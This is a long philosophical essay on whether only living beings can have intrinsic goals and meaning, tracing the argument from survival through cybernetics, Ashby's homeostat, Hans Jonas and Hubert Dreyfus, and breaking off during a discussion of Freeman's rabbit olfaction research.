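# Whether only living beings can have goals and meaning of their own: the argument from the need to survive

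## The question and the argument from survival

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that only living beings can have goals of their own, and that things can matter only to living beings. Their usual reason is that a living being has to act to stay alive. For example, a bacterium in water that is sweeter at one end tumbles about until it happens to point towards the sugar, then swims that way. A robot vacuum cleaner whose battery runs low drives back to its charging station. An onlooker could say that each is fetching the energy it needs, but on this view that is literally true only of the bacterium. A bacterium that finds no food eventually dies, so sugar is good for the bacterium itself. A robot with a flat battery remains intact, and only its owner has a reason to mind. Critics deny that the two differ in this way, because chemistry moves the bacterium just as a control program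 moves the robot, and in both cases the need is only part of the onlooker's description.

### Meaning, goals, motives and needs

Intrinsic meaning is the importance that a thing or event has for a system itself. A glass of water has it for a thirsty person. A thing has derived meaning only because someone else gives it that meaning. The word "water" on a bottle is a pattern of ink until someone reads it. Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton, the philosophers who supplied the bacterium example, distinguish the two as "original" and "derivative" meaning. Their *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (2008) adds that the importance of sugar is a relation between the molecule and an organism whose metabolism runs on it, rather than something in the molecule itself.

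Goals divide in a similar way. An alarm clock has the "goal" of ringing at seven, but that goal belongs to the sleeper who set it. The sleeper's own aim of catching a train is an intrinsic goal, one that belongs to the system itself rather than merely being assigned by a designer or read into it by an observer. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke 2009) applies the distinction to the thermostat. Froese and Ziemke argue that the thermostat's agenda comes from its designer, so talk of what it is concerned about can only be metaphor. They say the same of a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect the robot's behaviour, but in their view calling one of them "thirst" does not give the robot a desire to drink. Readers who think a desire is just an internal state with the right effects on behaviour will not accept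 this verdict, and the example alone gives them no reason to change their minds.

A motive is whatever moves a system to act, as hunger sends someone to the kitchen. A need is something without which a thing cannot continue or do well. People often have a need without a motive to meet it. A sailor on a long voyage needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it and doesn't crave lemons. A car also needs oil to keep running, but the driver is the one who wants it to run. The argument from survival treats the need to survive as a motive, but the sailor example shows that something in the system must first turn the need into action.

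### The argument in premises

The most compact statement of the argument comes from its opponents. Luís Botelho and three other computer scientists in Lisbon set out to build programs to which events matter, so they had to answer people who think this is impossible. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) report the objection that only living beings can develop intrinsic meanings, because only living beings have intrinsic motives, namely the need to survive. Written out in full, the argument has three premises.

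1. Things have intrinsic meaning for a system only if the system has intrinsic motives.
2. A system has intrinsic motives only if it must act to stay in existence.
3. Only living beings must act to stay in existence.

It follows that things have intrinsic meaning only for living beings.

Botelho and colleagues "fully agree" with the first premise, that intrinsic meaning requires a motivational system, because an event is important to someone when, and only when, it helps or hinders what they are after. They use "goals" to cover goals, desires, values and other motives, so the second premise can also be stated in terms of intrinsic goals. They dispute the rest of the argument, replying that simple organisms only follow rules, just as programs do.

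Botelho and colleagues cite two works for the argument, without a page number or a quotation. One is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, and the other is Thompson and Stapleton's article, which they date to 2009, the year of the journal issue. Whatever the argument's merits, there is some reason to ask whether either work contains it. Later in their article, Botelho and colleagues attribute a different thesis to Dreyfus, that a system needs a body whose needs give rise to motivated behaviour. That thesis doesn't mention life as such. Dreyfus opens his chapter on the body by criticising theories of intelligence that make no appeal to the fact that a person has one, and another chapter concerns "human needs". His claim is about what human intelligence requires, whereas the argument from survival is about what bacteria have and machines lack.

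### Necessity, sufficiency and exclusivity

Several claims appear together in this literature, and they are easy to confuse because they all link survival and goals.

| Claim | What it states | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A system has intrinsic goals only if it must act to stay in existence | Something with goals of its own that would go on existing whatever it did |
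| Sufficiency | A system that must act to stay in existence thereby has intrinsic goals | Something that must act to stay in existence and has no goals |
| Exclusivity | Only living beings must act to stay in existence | A lifeless thing, natural or built, that must act to stay in existence |

The conclusion that only living beings have intrinsic goals depends on two claims. The necessity claim is that anything with intrinsic goals must act to stay in existence. The exclusivity claim is that only living things must act to stay in existence. If both are true, a machine that is not alive has no goals of its own.

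The sufficiency claim, that every *S* is a *G*, is the converse of the necessity claim and does not imply it. Suppose someone built a robot librarian that would last for decades without doing anything to preserve itself, and suppose it somehow had a goal of its own, to keep the shelves in order. Because the librarian would not have to act to stay in existence, it would not be a counterexample to sufficiency or exclusivity. Yet it would be a lifeless thing with a goal of its own. Sufficiency and exclusivity can therefore both be true while the claim that only living beings have goals of their own is false.

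Much of what people say in favour of the argument supports the claim that needing to survive is sufficient for having goals, not that it is necessary. If the example of the bacterium succeeds, it shows that a very simple creature has something at stake simply because it must keep itself going. It doesn't show whether a machine with nothing at stake in its own survival could have goals from some other source. The biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023) gives a recent version of the argument: living systems manufacture themselves and are "therefore" able to set intrinsic goals, whereas an algorithm works towards a target function that comes from outside. This is an inference from self-manufacture to goals. To conclude that nothing else could have goals, one has to add the premise that goals cannot arise in any other way.

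Froese and Ziemke base the necessity claim on a contrast they take from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A machine at rest still exists, while an organism has to keep going to exist at all. They propose that concern begins with this difference. In a footnote, they concede that the grounding of a meaningful perspective in this precarious way of existing does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is a fair request, since many good scientific hypotheses start with no more support, but it means that the argument's main premise is a proposal, which an equally coherent rival theory could displace. They also don't settle whether metabolism is the only way to exist like this, so they leave the exclusivity claim open.

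Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who spent much of her career on artificial intelligence, wrote in *Robot says*, an essay adapted from a 2018 lecture, that nothing matters to AI systems and that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires. She held that needs belong to "autonomously existing systems – that is, living organisms", and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to artefacts. Her claim that only living things can have needs depends on the words "that is", which equate autonomously existing systems with living organisms. A blogger who quoted the passage in *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) asked on what grounds anyone could say that a future AI will not have needs, and what is so special about silicon. The question is a good one, but the blogger's own suggestion, that one might program an AI to have emotions or something with the same practical consequences, is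 weaker, because Froese and Ziemke's complaint about inputs labelled "hunger" applies to it. A better reply to Boden would be a machine that really does fall apart unless it acts.

Such a machine would also raise the question of what "living" means. If being alive just means having to act to stay in existence, exclusivity is true by definition, and any machine that met the condition would count as alive. The claim that only living beings have goals would then exclude no machine on the basis of its material or origin. If "living" means something narrower, such as being made of cells or having descended from other organisms, exclusivity becomes a claim about what exists and what engineers can build, and they could refute it by building such a machine.

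One can also deny that present machines have goals without relying on any of the three claims. The artificial-life researcher Harvey (2024) says that today's AI systems have no motivations of their own because people have overwhelmingly framed the problem as one of making tools for humans to use. He infers that if robots ever "take over", the blame might fall exclusively on the people using them. One can accept this account and still think that a different kind of artefact, alive or not, could have motives.

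### Two senses of following a rule

The critics' reply that simple organisms only follow rules depends on the word "follow", which has two senses. A planet follows Kepler's laws in the sense that its motion conforms to a regularity, which it cannot break. If astronomers found a planet that departed from its predicted path, they would look for an unseen body or correct the theory, not conclude that the planet had made a mistake. A driver who stops at a red light follows a rule in the sense that it guides her. She can break the rule, and if she does, she is at fault and the rule still holds.

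Botelho and colleagues define a rule-following system in the sense that applies to a planet. In any given state, the properties of that state and the forces that apply to the system's inner workings completely fix what the system does. They list electrical and gravitational forces for living beings, and for programs they count the instructions themselves among the forces. The definition covers planets, thermostats and bacteria, and they believe that even human behaviour emerges from mechanisms of this kind. So following rules in this sense cannot by itself show that a system lacks goals, or people would lack them too. Botelho and colleagues would agree, since they hope that a rule-following program can come to have meanings of its own.

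It is easy to fall into this ambiguity with computer programs, because a program is also a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If a software error makes the vacuum robot circle a table leg all afternoon, the processor has still conformed to its instructions and to the laws of physics. Something has gone wrong only by the standard of the programmer, who meant the robot to do something else, or of the owner. That standard is derived, in the same way as the meaning of the word on the bottle.

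Whether a bacterium swims towards food or into poison, its chemistry obeys the laws of physics as strictly as the processor does. Defenders of the argument from survival answer that swimming into poison is nevertheless worse for the bacterium, because it tends to end the bacterium's existence, and that no programmer or owner has to supply this standard. Their opponents reply that "worse" is again the observer's judgement. Both sides can accept that physical law governs everything the bacterium does, but they disagree about whether the standard comes from the bacterium or from the observer.

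Dreyfus drew on a related idea about people. The title of one of his chapters, "Orderly Behavior Without Recourse to Rules", makes sense once we distinguish rules that describe behaviour from rules that guide it. Behaviour can show a regular pattern, as a planet's motion does, without a rule guiding it.

### Importance, reference and experience

"Meaning" often stands for reference, which is what a symbol picks out, but it can also stand for importance, which is the sense that concerns the argument from survival. The word "sugar" on a packet refers to the same thing for a child who likes sweets and for a diabetic who has to count every gram, but the importance of sugar to each of them is very different. Botelho and colleagues explicitly separate the two senses and note that much of robotics addresses only reference, as when robots develop a shared vocabulary and connect each word with an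 object or a category of objects. A robot may be able to name every block on the table even though it makes no difference to the robot whether the blocks are there. If Thompson and Stapleton are right, sugar is important to a bacterium even though the bacterium has no word or symbol for it.

Conscious experience is a separate question. A parent who notices that the children are in the room has the information that they are present and also a certain feeling. Botelho and colleagues call awareness of the information "cold" and awareness with feeling "phenomenal", and they divide importance the same way. They give the example of a factory robot that welds car doors and has come to interpret its own work as aimed at finished doors. If the welding station breaks down and the robot registers that this stands in the way of its goal, it has a cold concern. If it also felt the setback, the concern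 would be phenomenal. Botelho and colleagues claim to have made progress only with the cold kind.

Even cold concern, as they define it, requires the system to recognise that the thing is important to it, and therefore to see itself as having goals. A bacterium presumably does not meet this standard, however much depends on the sugar. For Thompson and Stapleton, it is enough that the organism regulates its behaviour by what helps or harms its own continuation. Some of the disagreement over whether sugar has meaning for a bacterium therefore comes from two different standards for "meaning for the system itself". Intrinsic meaning, as defined above, requires importance to the system but leaves open whether the system also recognises that importance or feels anything.

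"Concern" and "caring" ordinarily refer to feelings, so using these words can easily bring in the question of feeling by accident. Froese and Ziemke come close to doing this when they say that a robot does not care what it is doing and then, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that there is nothing it is like to be such a robot. Someone could accept the first statement and have no opinion on the second. Defenders of the argument are more guarded about living things. Botelho and colleagues note that Thompson, and Froese in later work, decline to equate the meaning that sugar has for a bacterium with the first-person perspective of a conscious being.

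## 1943 to 1966: purposeful machines and Jonas's answer from metabolism

The dispute over whether a machine can have a purpose of its own took its modern form during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction from the Santa Fe Institute Press, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. He, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a definition. Wiener later named the resulting field, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, "cybernetics".

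### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object through its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave aside what it consists of. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if feedback from the goal corrects it along the way.

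Many machines do not count as purposeful. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. People can fire a gun at a target or at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". They do not explain how the mechanism works, but such a torpedo could have a microphone on each side of its nose and seek a ship with noisy propellers.

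1. The ship lies to the left, so the left microphone picks up more noise than the right one.
2. The difference between the two signals indicates how far the torpedo is off course. This is the error.
3. A motor turns the rudder to the left, and the larger the error, the further it turns.
4. As the nose swings round, the two signals become more equal, the error shrinks and the rudder straightens.
5. If the ship changes course, or the torpedo swings too far, a new error appears and the rudder moves to reduce it.

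Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal works against the error that produced it. The present error steers the torpedo at each moment, so its behaviour can be both purposeful and fully determined without any cause in the future. This mattered to Rosenblueth and colleagues, who thought that purpose had been discredited mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one.

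They also used the definition to explain a disorder. When a light-seeking machine overshoots its target, the feedback may turn it back too far, so that it swings more and more widely until it misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings further and further in a similar way and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is good evidence that one analysis can cover how animals and machines reach a target, but it doesn't explain why the patient wants a drink.

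The definition's weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it is vague and defend the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects a purpose and leaves the muscles to follow, and they regard this as a physiological fact rather than an interpretation. That may be true of people, but it doesn't help with the torpedo, which makes no decisions. If the ship tows a noisemaker and the torpedo hits that instead, the microphones were balanced to the end and there was no error left to correct, yet the navy that fired the torpedo would say that it missed. The mechanism alone does not determine whether the goal was the ship or the noise. "Intrinsic" therefore means less in the 1943 paper than in "intrinsic goal", because the correction takes place inside the torpedo but somebody may have assigned the goal.

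Rosenblueth and colleagues listed structural differences between organisms and machines, such as the large protein molecules of organisms and the simple metals of machines. But they knew of no quality that all members of one group had and the other group lacked, and they saw no reason to study the two by different methods until someone found such a quality.

### Ashby's homeostat

The torpedo reaches its goal by blowing itself up, so purpose in the 1943 sense need not involve survival. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby connected the two in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He treated the brain, like every other organ, as a specialised means to survival, and asked how a mechanism could learn to behave in ways that keep an animal alive.

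Ashby first needed an objective definition of survival. A man whose hair is cut from four inches to one is in no danger, but if his blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called quantities "essential variables" if they matter to survival in this way and are so closely linked that a marked change in one sooner or later brings marked changes in the others. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. For example, blood glucose should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also becomes hungry and eats. A cat that moves closer as the fire burns low is also keeping an essential variable, the temperature of its skin, within limits.

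But a kitten has to learn where to sit by a fire, and may begin by pawing at the flames. Ashby wanted to know how its behaviour could improve if the brain is only a mechanism and nobody adjusts it from outside. He built a machine, the homeostat, to test his answer.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet that swings on a pivot. The angle of each magnet controls an electric current that its unit sends to the other three, and this current pushes their magnets. Each magnet's movement therefore affects the others, which in turn affect it. Depending on the direction and strength of these pushes, the magnets either settle at the centre or swing away from it faster and faster. In each unit, a stepping switch with 25 positions can control some of these connections. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

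As long as a magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the centre, its switch stays where it is. When the magnet swings beyond that limit, the switch moves to the next position, which changes the connections, and it keeps moving from position to position until the magnet returns. No part of the machine works out which setting would be best, and the new values don't depend on what went wrong. A setting lasts only if it is stable, meaning that it keeps every magnet within the limit. Ashby called a system like this "ultrastable".

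In a test with a single unit, he reversed a connection so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet passed the limit, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to bring it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable and then settled at new values. It became unstable again when he lifted the fibre away, so the new values had depended on the fibre.

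Ashby thought this modelled survival because he had defined survival as a kind of stability, in which an animal's essential variables stay within limits. On this view, a system that changes its own connections until it is stable does what an animal does when it learns to avoid harm. He found the same pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist H. S. Jennings had studied. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at it, *Stentor* usually bent aside, then briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It stopped changing its behaviour once it had escaped the grains. Ashby added that an animal must reach the point of trying something new before it reaches the limit at which it dies.

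The homeostat's switch moves when a magnet swings past 45 degrees, but crossing that limit isn't lethal, and in Ashby's own tests the magnet came back undamaged. Ashby's method for finding an animal's essential variables is to look for disturbances that grow until the "machine" changes into something very different. The angles of the magnets don't pass this test, because a homeostat with its magnets far off centre, or with its power off, is still a homeostat. It can still serve as a test of his reasoning about stability, which is why he built it. But it shows how something could regulate itself as a living thing does without being able to die. Engineers later built robots on Ashby's idea, some of them hoping to supply what the homeostat lacked.

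### Serving a purpose and having one

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas published "A Critique of Cybernetics" in 1953 and included it in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. Sachs (2022) explains in the draft paper *Naturalized Teleology* that Jonas objected to the philosophical claim that engineers' concepts, such as feedback, apply literally, and not just by analogy, to animal behaviour and even to thought. Jonas did not object to feedback as engineering.

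Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, shows the difference. The engine spins a pair of weights, which move further apart as it speeds up. A linkage then partly closes the throttle, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. The governor serves the mill owner's purpose of keeping the speed steady. If someone fits the linkage backwards and the engine races until it breaks, the owner suffers the loss.

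Jonas also returned to the torpedo. If a human pilot steers it, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is an instrument. The pilot could be replaced with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. According to Sachs, Jonas argues that the regulator has no purpose, because it is another mechanical part that resists decay no better than the rest, and that the torpedo as a whole cannot suddenly have acquired one either. This argument is not strong by itself. If a second pilot took over from the first, the purpose could pass to him along with the job. Rosenblueth and colleagues might say the same of the regulator, so Jonas has to name something that a pilot has and a regulator lacks.

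Jonas argues that feedback leaves out need, or concern. A fox chases a rabbit because it is hungry. Feedback explains how the fox stays on the rabbit's track, but not why catching the rabbit matters to the fox. For Jonas, it matters because an animal has to keep going to exist, whereas a machine exists even at rest. A steam engine shut down on Friday will still be there on Monday, but a fox whose heart, lungs and cells all stop will be dead. Froese and Ziemke later took this contrast from him.

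The contrast is slightly overstated, because some tiny animals, such as tardigrades, can dry out, show almost no metabolism for years and revive in water. Jonas could answer that they have only postponed the need to keep going, since a tardigrade that never revives has died. But the claim that an animal must resume its activity at some point is weaker than the claim that its existence consists in that activity at every moment.

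### Metabolism, need and concern

Jonas had found the basis for his contrast long before he wrote about cybernetics. In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, he observed that a particle of matter continues to be what it is regardless of what it does, whereas a living form preserves itself only by constantly changing the matter it is made of.

This exchange of matter is metabolism, and *The Phenomenon of Life* makes it the basis of a theory of what living things are. The milk a calf drinks becomes part of the calf, whereas the petrol a car burns doesn't become part of the engine. The calf is therefore free of its matter in one respect, because it can lose any particular atom and remain the same calf, but it also depends on matter, because it must always find more. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom".

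Jonas argued that an organism ceases to exist if it stops renewing itself, so its existence is never secure and it has to achieve it again at every moment. In a related essay, "Biological Foundations of Individuality", he wrote that need "obtains only where existence is unassured and identity a continual task" (the essay is discussed at length in Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020, *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*). What the organism needs lies outside it, so it must be open to its surroundings. It has a world in which some things help it to continue and others do not, and Jonas took this to involve a concern for its own existence, however dim.

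Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux argue that, for Jonas, an organism preserves itself by changing, so he did not mean homeostasis. It grows and ages, and by going beyond its present state it makes more complex forms of life possible. Ashby, by contrast, had considered whether constancy or change is more important in living things and chose constancy. For him, an animal's activity is important only insofar as it keeps the essential variables within their limits.

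Even if Jonas was right about metabolism, one can ask how he knew that concern comes with it. He imagined an observer with no body who knew every law of physics and could trace every particle. This observer would see matter flowing together and apart, but have no reason to regard an organism as a real individual rather than a passing arrangement. Jonas thought people can recognize organisms as individuals because they have living bodies themselves. The cognitive scientist Di Paolo uses Jonas's own phrase for this, "inside knowledge". Hunger plausibly teaches a person what it is to need something, but it is much less obvious that people can apply this knowledge to a bacterium, and critics have accused Jonas of projecting human purposes onto organisms. Enactivists still adopted his account decades later. They regard cognition as the activity by which a self-maintaining being brings forth a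 world that matters to it.

Jonas also did not think a living thing had to renew every one of its parts. Dheur and Saupe point out in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* that a short appendix in *The Phenomenon of Life* excludes DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals from metabolism and treats them as material that stays the same. Excluding nerve cells is awkward for him, since an animal's brain presumably has a great deal to do with what concerns the animal. Biologists would now say that he exaggerated, because nerve cells can last a lifetime but replace most of their molecules in that time.

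### Whether metabolism is necessary

If Jonas is right that the governor and the torpedo have feedback but no purposes of their own, then feedback is not sufficient for having a purpose. Concluding that metabolism is necessary requires the further premise that concern can have no other source, as does Jaeger's inference from self-manufacture to goals.

Jonas's account of need gives that premise some support. If a thing would go on existing whatever happened, it is hard to see what it could lose. But a thing can lose something other than its existence. The robot librarian imagined earlier, which lasts for decades without preserving itself, could lose the order on its shelves. Jonas would say this is a loss only to the library's users. He may be right, but if his only reason is that the robot's existence is not at stake, he is assuming the necessity claim rather than arguing for it.

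Sachs accepts Jonas's critique of feedback but rejects his conclusion that no scientific account could explain needful freedom. He relies on recent work in theoretical biology that describes an organism as a set of structures that sustain one another while matter and energy pass through. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds in the enzymes that help to make the membrane. This circular causation differs from that of the governor, which keeps the engine's speed steady but has no part in making its own weights. If Sachs is right, the difference between a cell and a governor lies in their organisation, and an engineer could at least try to build a machine organised like a cell.

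Simpler machines already challenge the contrast between running and resting. Ashby imagined using a homeostat as the automatic pilot of an aeroplane. If its connections were reversed, an ordinary automatic pilot would roll the plane further and further, but a homeostat would do so only until the roll reached its limit, and would then change its settings until the plane levelled out. A plane in flight has to keep acting to remain intact. Jonas could reply that this is true only because somebody took it up, and that it can exist at rest in its hangar.

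Imagined as a test case, a robot made of a fast-corroding metal must repaint itself every hour, wherever it is, or it will crumble. This robot has to keep going in order to exist, which is all that the 1953 contrast requires. It doesn't satisfy the 1966 account, because the paint protects parts that somebody else made and the robot never turns it into new parts. Jonas would say that the robot looks after itself but doesn't continually produce itself, as an organism does.

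That is a real difference, but it isn't clear why concern should depend on it. The robot's existence is as insecure as a bacterium's, and need was supposed to come from insecure existence. Jonas also can't rule the robot out just because it has lasting parts, since he accepted that animals have some. Anyone who finds it absurd that the robot should be concerned about paint has to explain what replacing molecules adds in the bacterium's case.

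A machine might also gather its own materials, rebuild all its parts from them and fall apart when it stopped. It would satisfy the 1966 account too, at least as far as metabolism goes. In "Biological Foundations of Individuality", Jonas defines individuals as things "whose being is their own doing" and then claims, on the available evidence, that only organisms fit the definition. This second step amounts to the exclusivity claim, and the machine would refute it unless we called the machine alive. Jonas could still say that we recognise concern only through our own living bodies and find none in the machine. But the machine might have concerns that we fail to recognise.

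## 1972 to 2007: Dreyfus on human needs and meaning

Jonas had asked why anything matters to an organism. Hubert Dreyfus came to needs by asking why computer programs could prove theorems in logic but did badly at things most adults find easy. He taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that students from the artificial intelligence laboratory would come to his course on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and tell him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence in over two thousand years, and that the laboratory was now succeeding.

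In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that laboratory work on artificial intelligence was failing too. The third part of the book describes how people do what the programs could not, with a chapter each on the body, the situation a person is in, and human needs. He offers a description of experience rather than a scientific theory, and admits that it is vaguer and less experimental than the theories he wants it to replace.

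### How people find the relevant facts

Suppose a program bets on a horse race. It can store each horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition, and Dreyfus thought that with these facts it might do better than an average handicapper (someone who predicts race results). But the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner that morning. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes at length, adds the example of a jockey whose mother died the day before. The program may well contain the fact that people often do less than their best after a bereavement, but nobody will have filed it under "betting", because it bears on countless other things.

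If the program instead looks up everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it will also find irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs. It could test each fact for an effect on the race, but then it would never finish. If it rules some out beforehand, it will sometimes rule out the one that decides the race. Descriptions of typical situations don't solve the problem either, because the program must first recognise which situation it is in. A knife means one thing in a kitchen and another in a fight, but the program can't tell the two situations apart unless it already has a way to pick out the relevant features.

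Dreyfus answers that people don't start from a store of neutral facts. The handicapper wants to pick a winner, and he knows from his own life what it is to strain to win and to hear terrible news. When he reads the name of the jockey's mother in the obituary column, he sees it at once as a danger to his bet. Taylor gives the example of a man who has fallen among thugs. The man sees a bulge in someone's pocket as a threat, without first observing the bulge and then working out how important it is. Seeing it that way is part of being afraid for his life.

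This describes well what it is like to notice something, but Dreyfus also drew a conclusion about machines. He saw no reason to think that anything without human capacities and needs could find its way about in a world that people have organised around those capacities and needs. A language model today can readily suggest that the mother's death might affect the race. This counts against his conclusion, though it doesn't show that the race matters to the model.

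### Why a list of goals is not enough

In his chapter on needs, Dreyfus argues that people see things in light of what they are doing, that their tasks serve goals, and that those goals serve the needs of individuals and societies. If people use their goals to find the relevant facts, programmers could seemingly give a computer goals for the same purpose, in the form of a utility function, which is a list of objectives and their priorities.

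Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, had already objected that people have values whereas machines have only objectives. He argued that any two objects share the same number of predicates if we count every predicate. Two swans are then no more alike than a swan and a teapot. They look more alike because people treat some predicates as more important than others, which Watanabe thought depends on people's values. Dreyfus liked the conclusion but noticed that Watanabe had not shown that values are anything more than vague objectives, which a program could represent as a range on a scale.

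Dreyfus argued that a machine's table of objectives has to be specific, whereas a human concern becomes only as specific as the situation demands. A father who takes his children to the beach wants them to be safe, but he has no list of dangers in his head. When a dog runs up, his concern becomes a concern about the dog. Dreyfus added that the machine has to check its table at set intervals, while the father's concern affects what he notices all afternoon. For the same reason, he was unimpressed by programs in which an "emotion" could interrupt work on one problem and switch the program to another. He thought emotions guide people's thinking rather than just interrupting it.

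The complaint that programs consult their tables only at intervals applies more to the programs of the time than to programs in general, since a faster machine could consult its table at every step. A table also does not have to list every danger separately if the program can learn to recognise new ones. Dreyfus needed a difference that better engineering would not remove, and he looked for it in how people come to know what they need.

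### Needs that people discover by meeting them

Dreyfus writes that when people feel a need, they do not at first know what they need. They are restless or uncomfortable, and they search until something relieves the feeling. It seems to them only then that they needed this thing all along. He takes the idea from the philosopher Samuel Todes, who called the relief "gratification" and the first fulfilment of a need a "creative discovery".

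Dreyfus's main example is falling in love. Before a man falls in love with a particular woman, he doesn't need her. Once he finds the relationship gratifying, he needs her and nobody else, and he sees himself as having lacked her before. Dreyfus says that the man had a general need from the start, but that it was not yet determinate. On this account, the man has both learned something about himself and become a different sort of person.

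This causes trouble for a list of objectives. A program's objective usually describes in advance what would satisfy it, and the program compares each candidate with that description. A man might list the qualities he wants in a wife and then fall in love with a woman who has none of them. He could correct the list afterwards, but he did not use it to find her.

Dreyfus says that whole societies can discover needs too. He claims that Christianity made possible a kind of love that did not exist in ancient Greece, and that people came to suspect heroism of being pride and to look for goodness in the sacrifices of saints. He infers that culture can modify and override even instinctual needs, and that human beings therefore have no fixed nature for a programmer to write down. He also makes a more technical argument that a digital machine cannot simulate needs that are still indeterminate, because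 it exists only as a series of determinate states.

### Whether Dreyfus argued from survival

In Dreyfus's chapter on needs, the word "survival" occurs only in a quotation from the psychologist N. S. Sutherland, with whom he disagrees. Sutherland had written that hunger, thirst and other drives exist for the sake of survival, and that one could imagine intelligent systems with none of them. Dreyfus replies that people's bodily needs give them their sense of the task at hand, which makes some things significant and others not. He doesn't argue that only a system that has to survive can have goals. His subject is how people manage to behave intelligently, and he doesn't ask what a thing must be like to have any goals at all.

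Some of the needs Dreyfus has in mind help keep people alive. Hunger is a bodily need, and Taylor's man among thugs fears for his life. But the handicapper's wish to pick a winner organises what he sees in just the same way, and he doesn't need a winner to survive. The saint's idea of goodness may even require him to give up his life.

A remark elsewhere in the book makes it still harder to find the argument from survival in it. Dreyfus imagines a Martian on earth who shares no human purposes, and says that sorting the relevant from the irrelevant would be as hopeless for the Martian as for a computer. The Martian is presumably alive and has to eat, but he is still in the computer's position because he lacks a human life.

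Dreyfus also mentions the stickleback, a small fish for which a red spot always means that it is time to mate. (He says the female has the red spot, but it is the male that turns red.) In human life, by contrast, he thinks hardly anything has the same significance every time. He sorts intelligent activities into four types and thinks a digital computer can simulate two of them, one of which includes innate responses to rigid patterns. A bacterium's response to sugar would presumably belong there too. His claim is about simulating behaviour, and he doesn't discuss whether sugar matters to the bacterium. Still, it would be odd to rest a case against machines on bacteria after classing behaviour like theirs as something a computer can simulate.

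Botelho and colleagues are therefore partly right about him. Dreyfus connects meaning with motives and denies that computers have the motives that give the human world its meaning. He accepts the first premise of the argument from survival, but only as applied to people. His chapter on needs contains neither the necessity claim (that a system has intrinsic goals only if it must act to stay in existence) nor the claim that only living beings have such goals. Others have come closer to these claims. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, Nasuto and Bishop count "metabolic imperatives" among the bodily states that ground meaning.

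The mistake affects the reply as well as the citation. Botelho and colleagues answer the argument by pointing out that natural forces fully determine what simple organisms do. But Dreyfus was writing about people, and he accepted that the human nervous system is a physical object whose exchanges of energy with the world must in principle fit a mathematical function. He denied that people process information by applying rules to separate facts, and one can agree with him about that while accepting every law of physics.

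### Freeman's rabbits

By 2007 some researchers had applied Heidegger's ideas in the laboratory. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their sensors instead of using an internal model of the world. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Dreyfus thought this work was progress, but objected that the designers had decided in advance what could be relevant. When a block of ice came close to Pengi's player, a rule determined the response, such as a kick, and the program learned nothing from the result.

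Dreyfus found a more promising idea in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied smell and other senses in rabbits. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds something it needs, such as a carrot. The smell activates neurons in the olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. Neurons that are active together become more strongly connected, and the better the carrot satisfies the rabbit's hunger, the stronger the connections become.

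The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb goes into irregular activity and then tends towards a stable pattern, much as a ball dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. The stable pattern is called an "attractor", and the states that lead to it, like the sides of the bowl, are its "basin of attraction". The rabbit's brain forms a new basin for each kind of smell that becomes significant to it.

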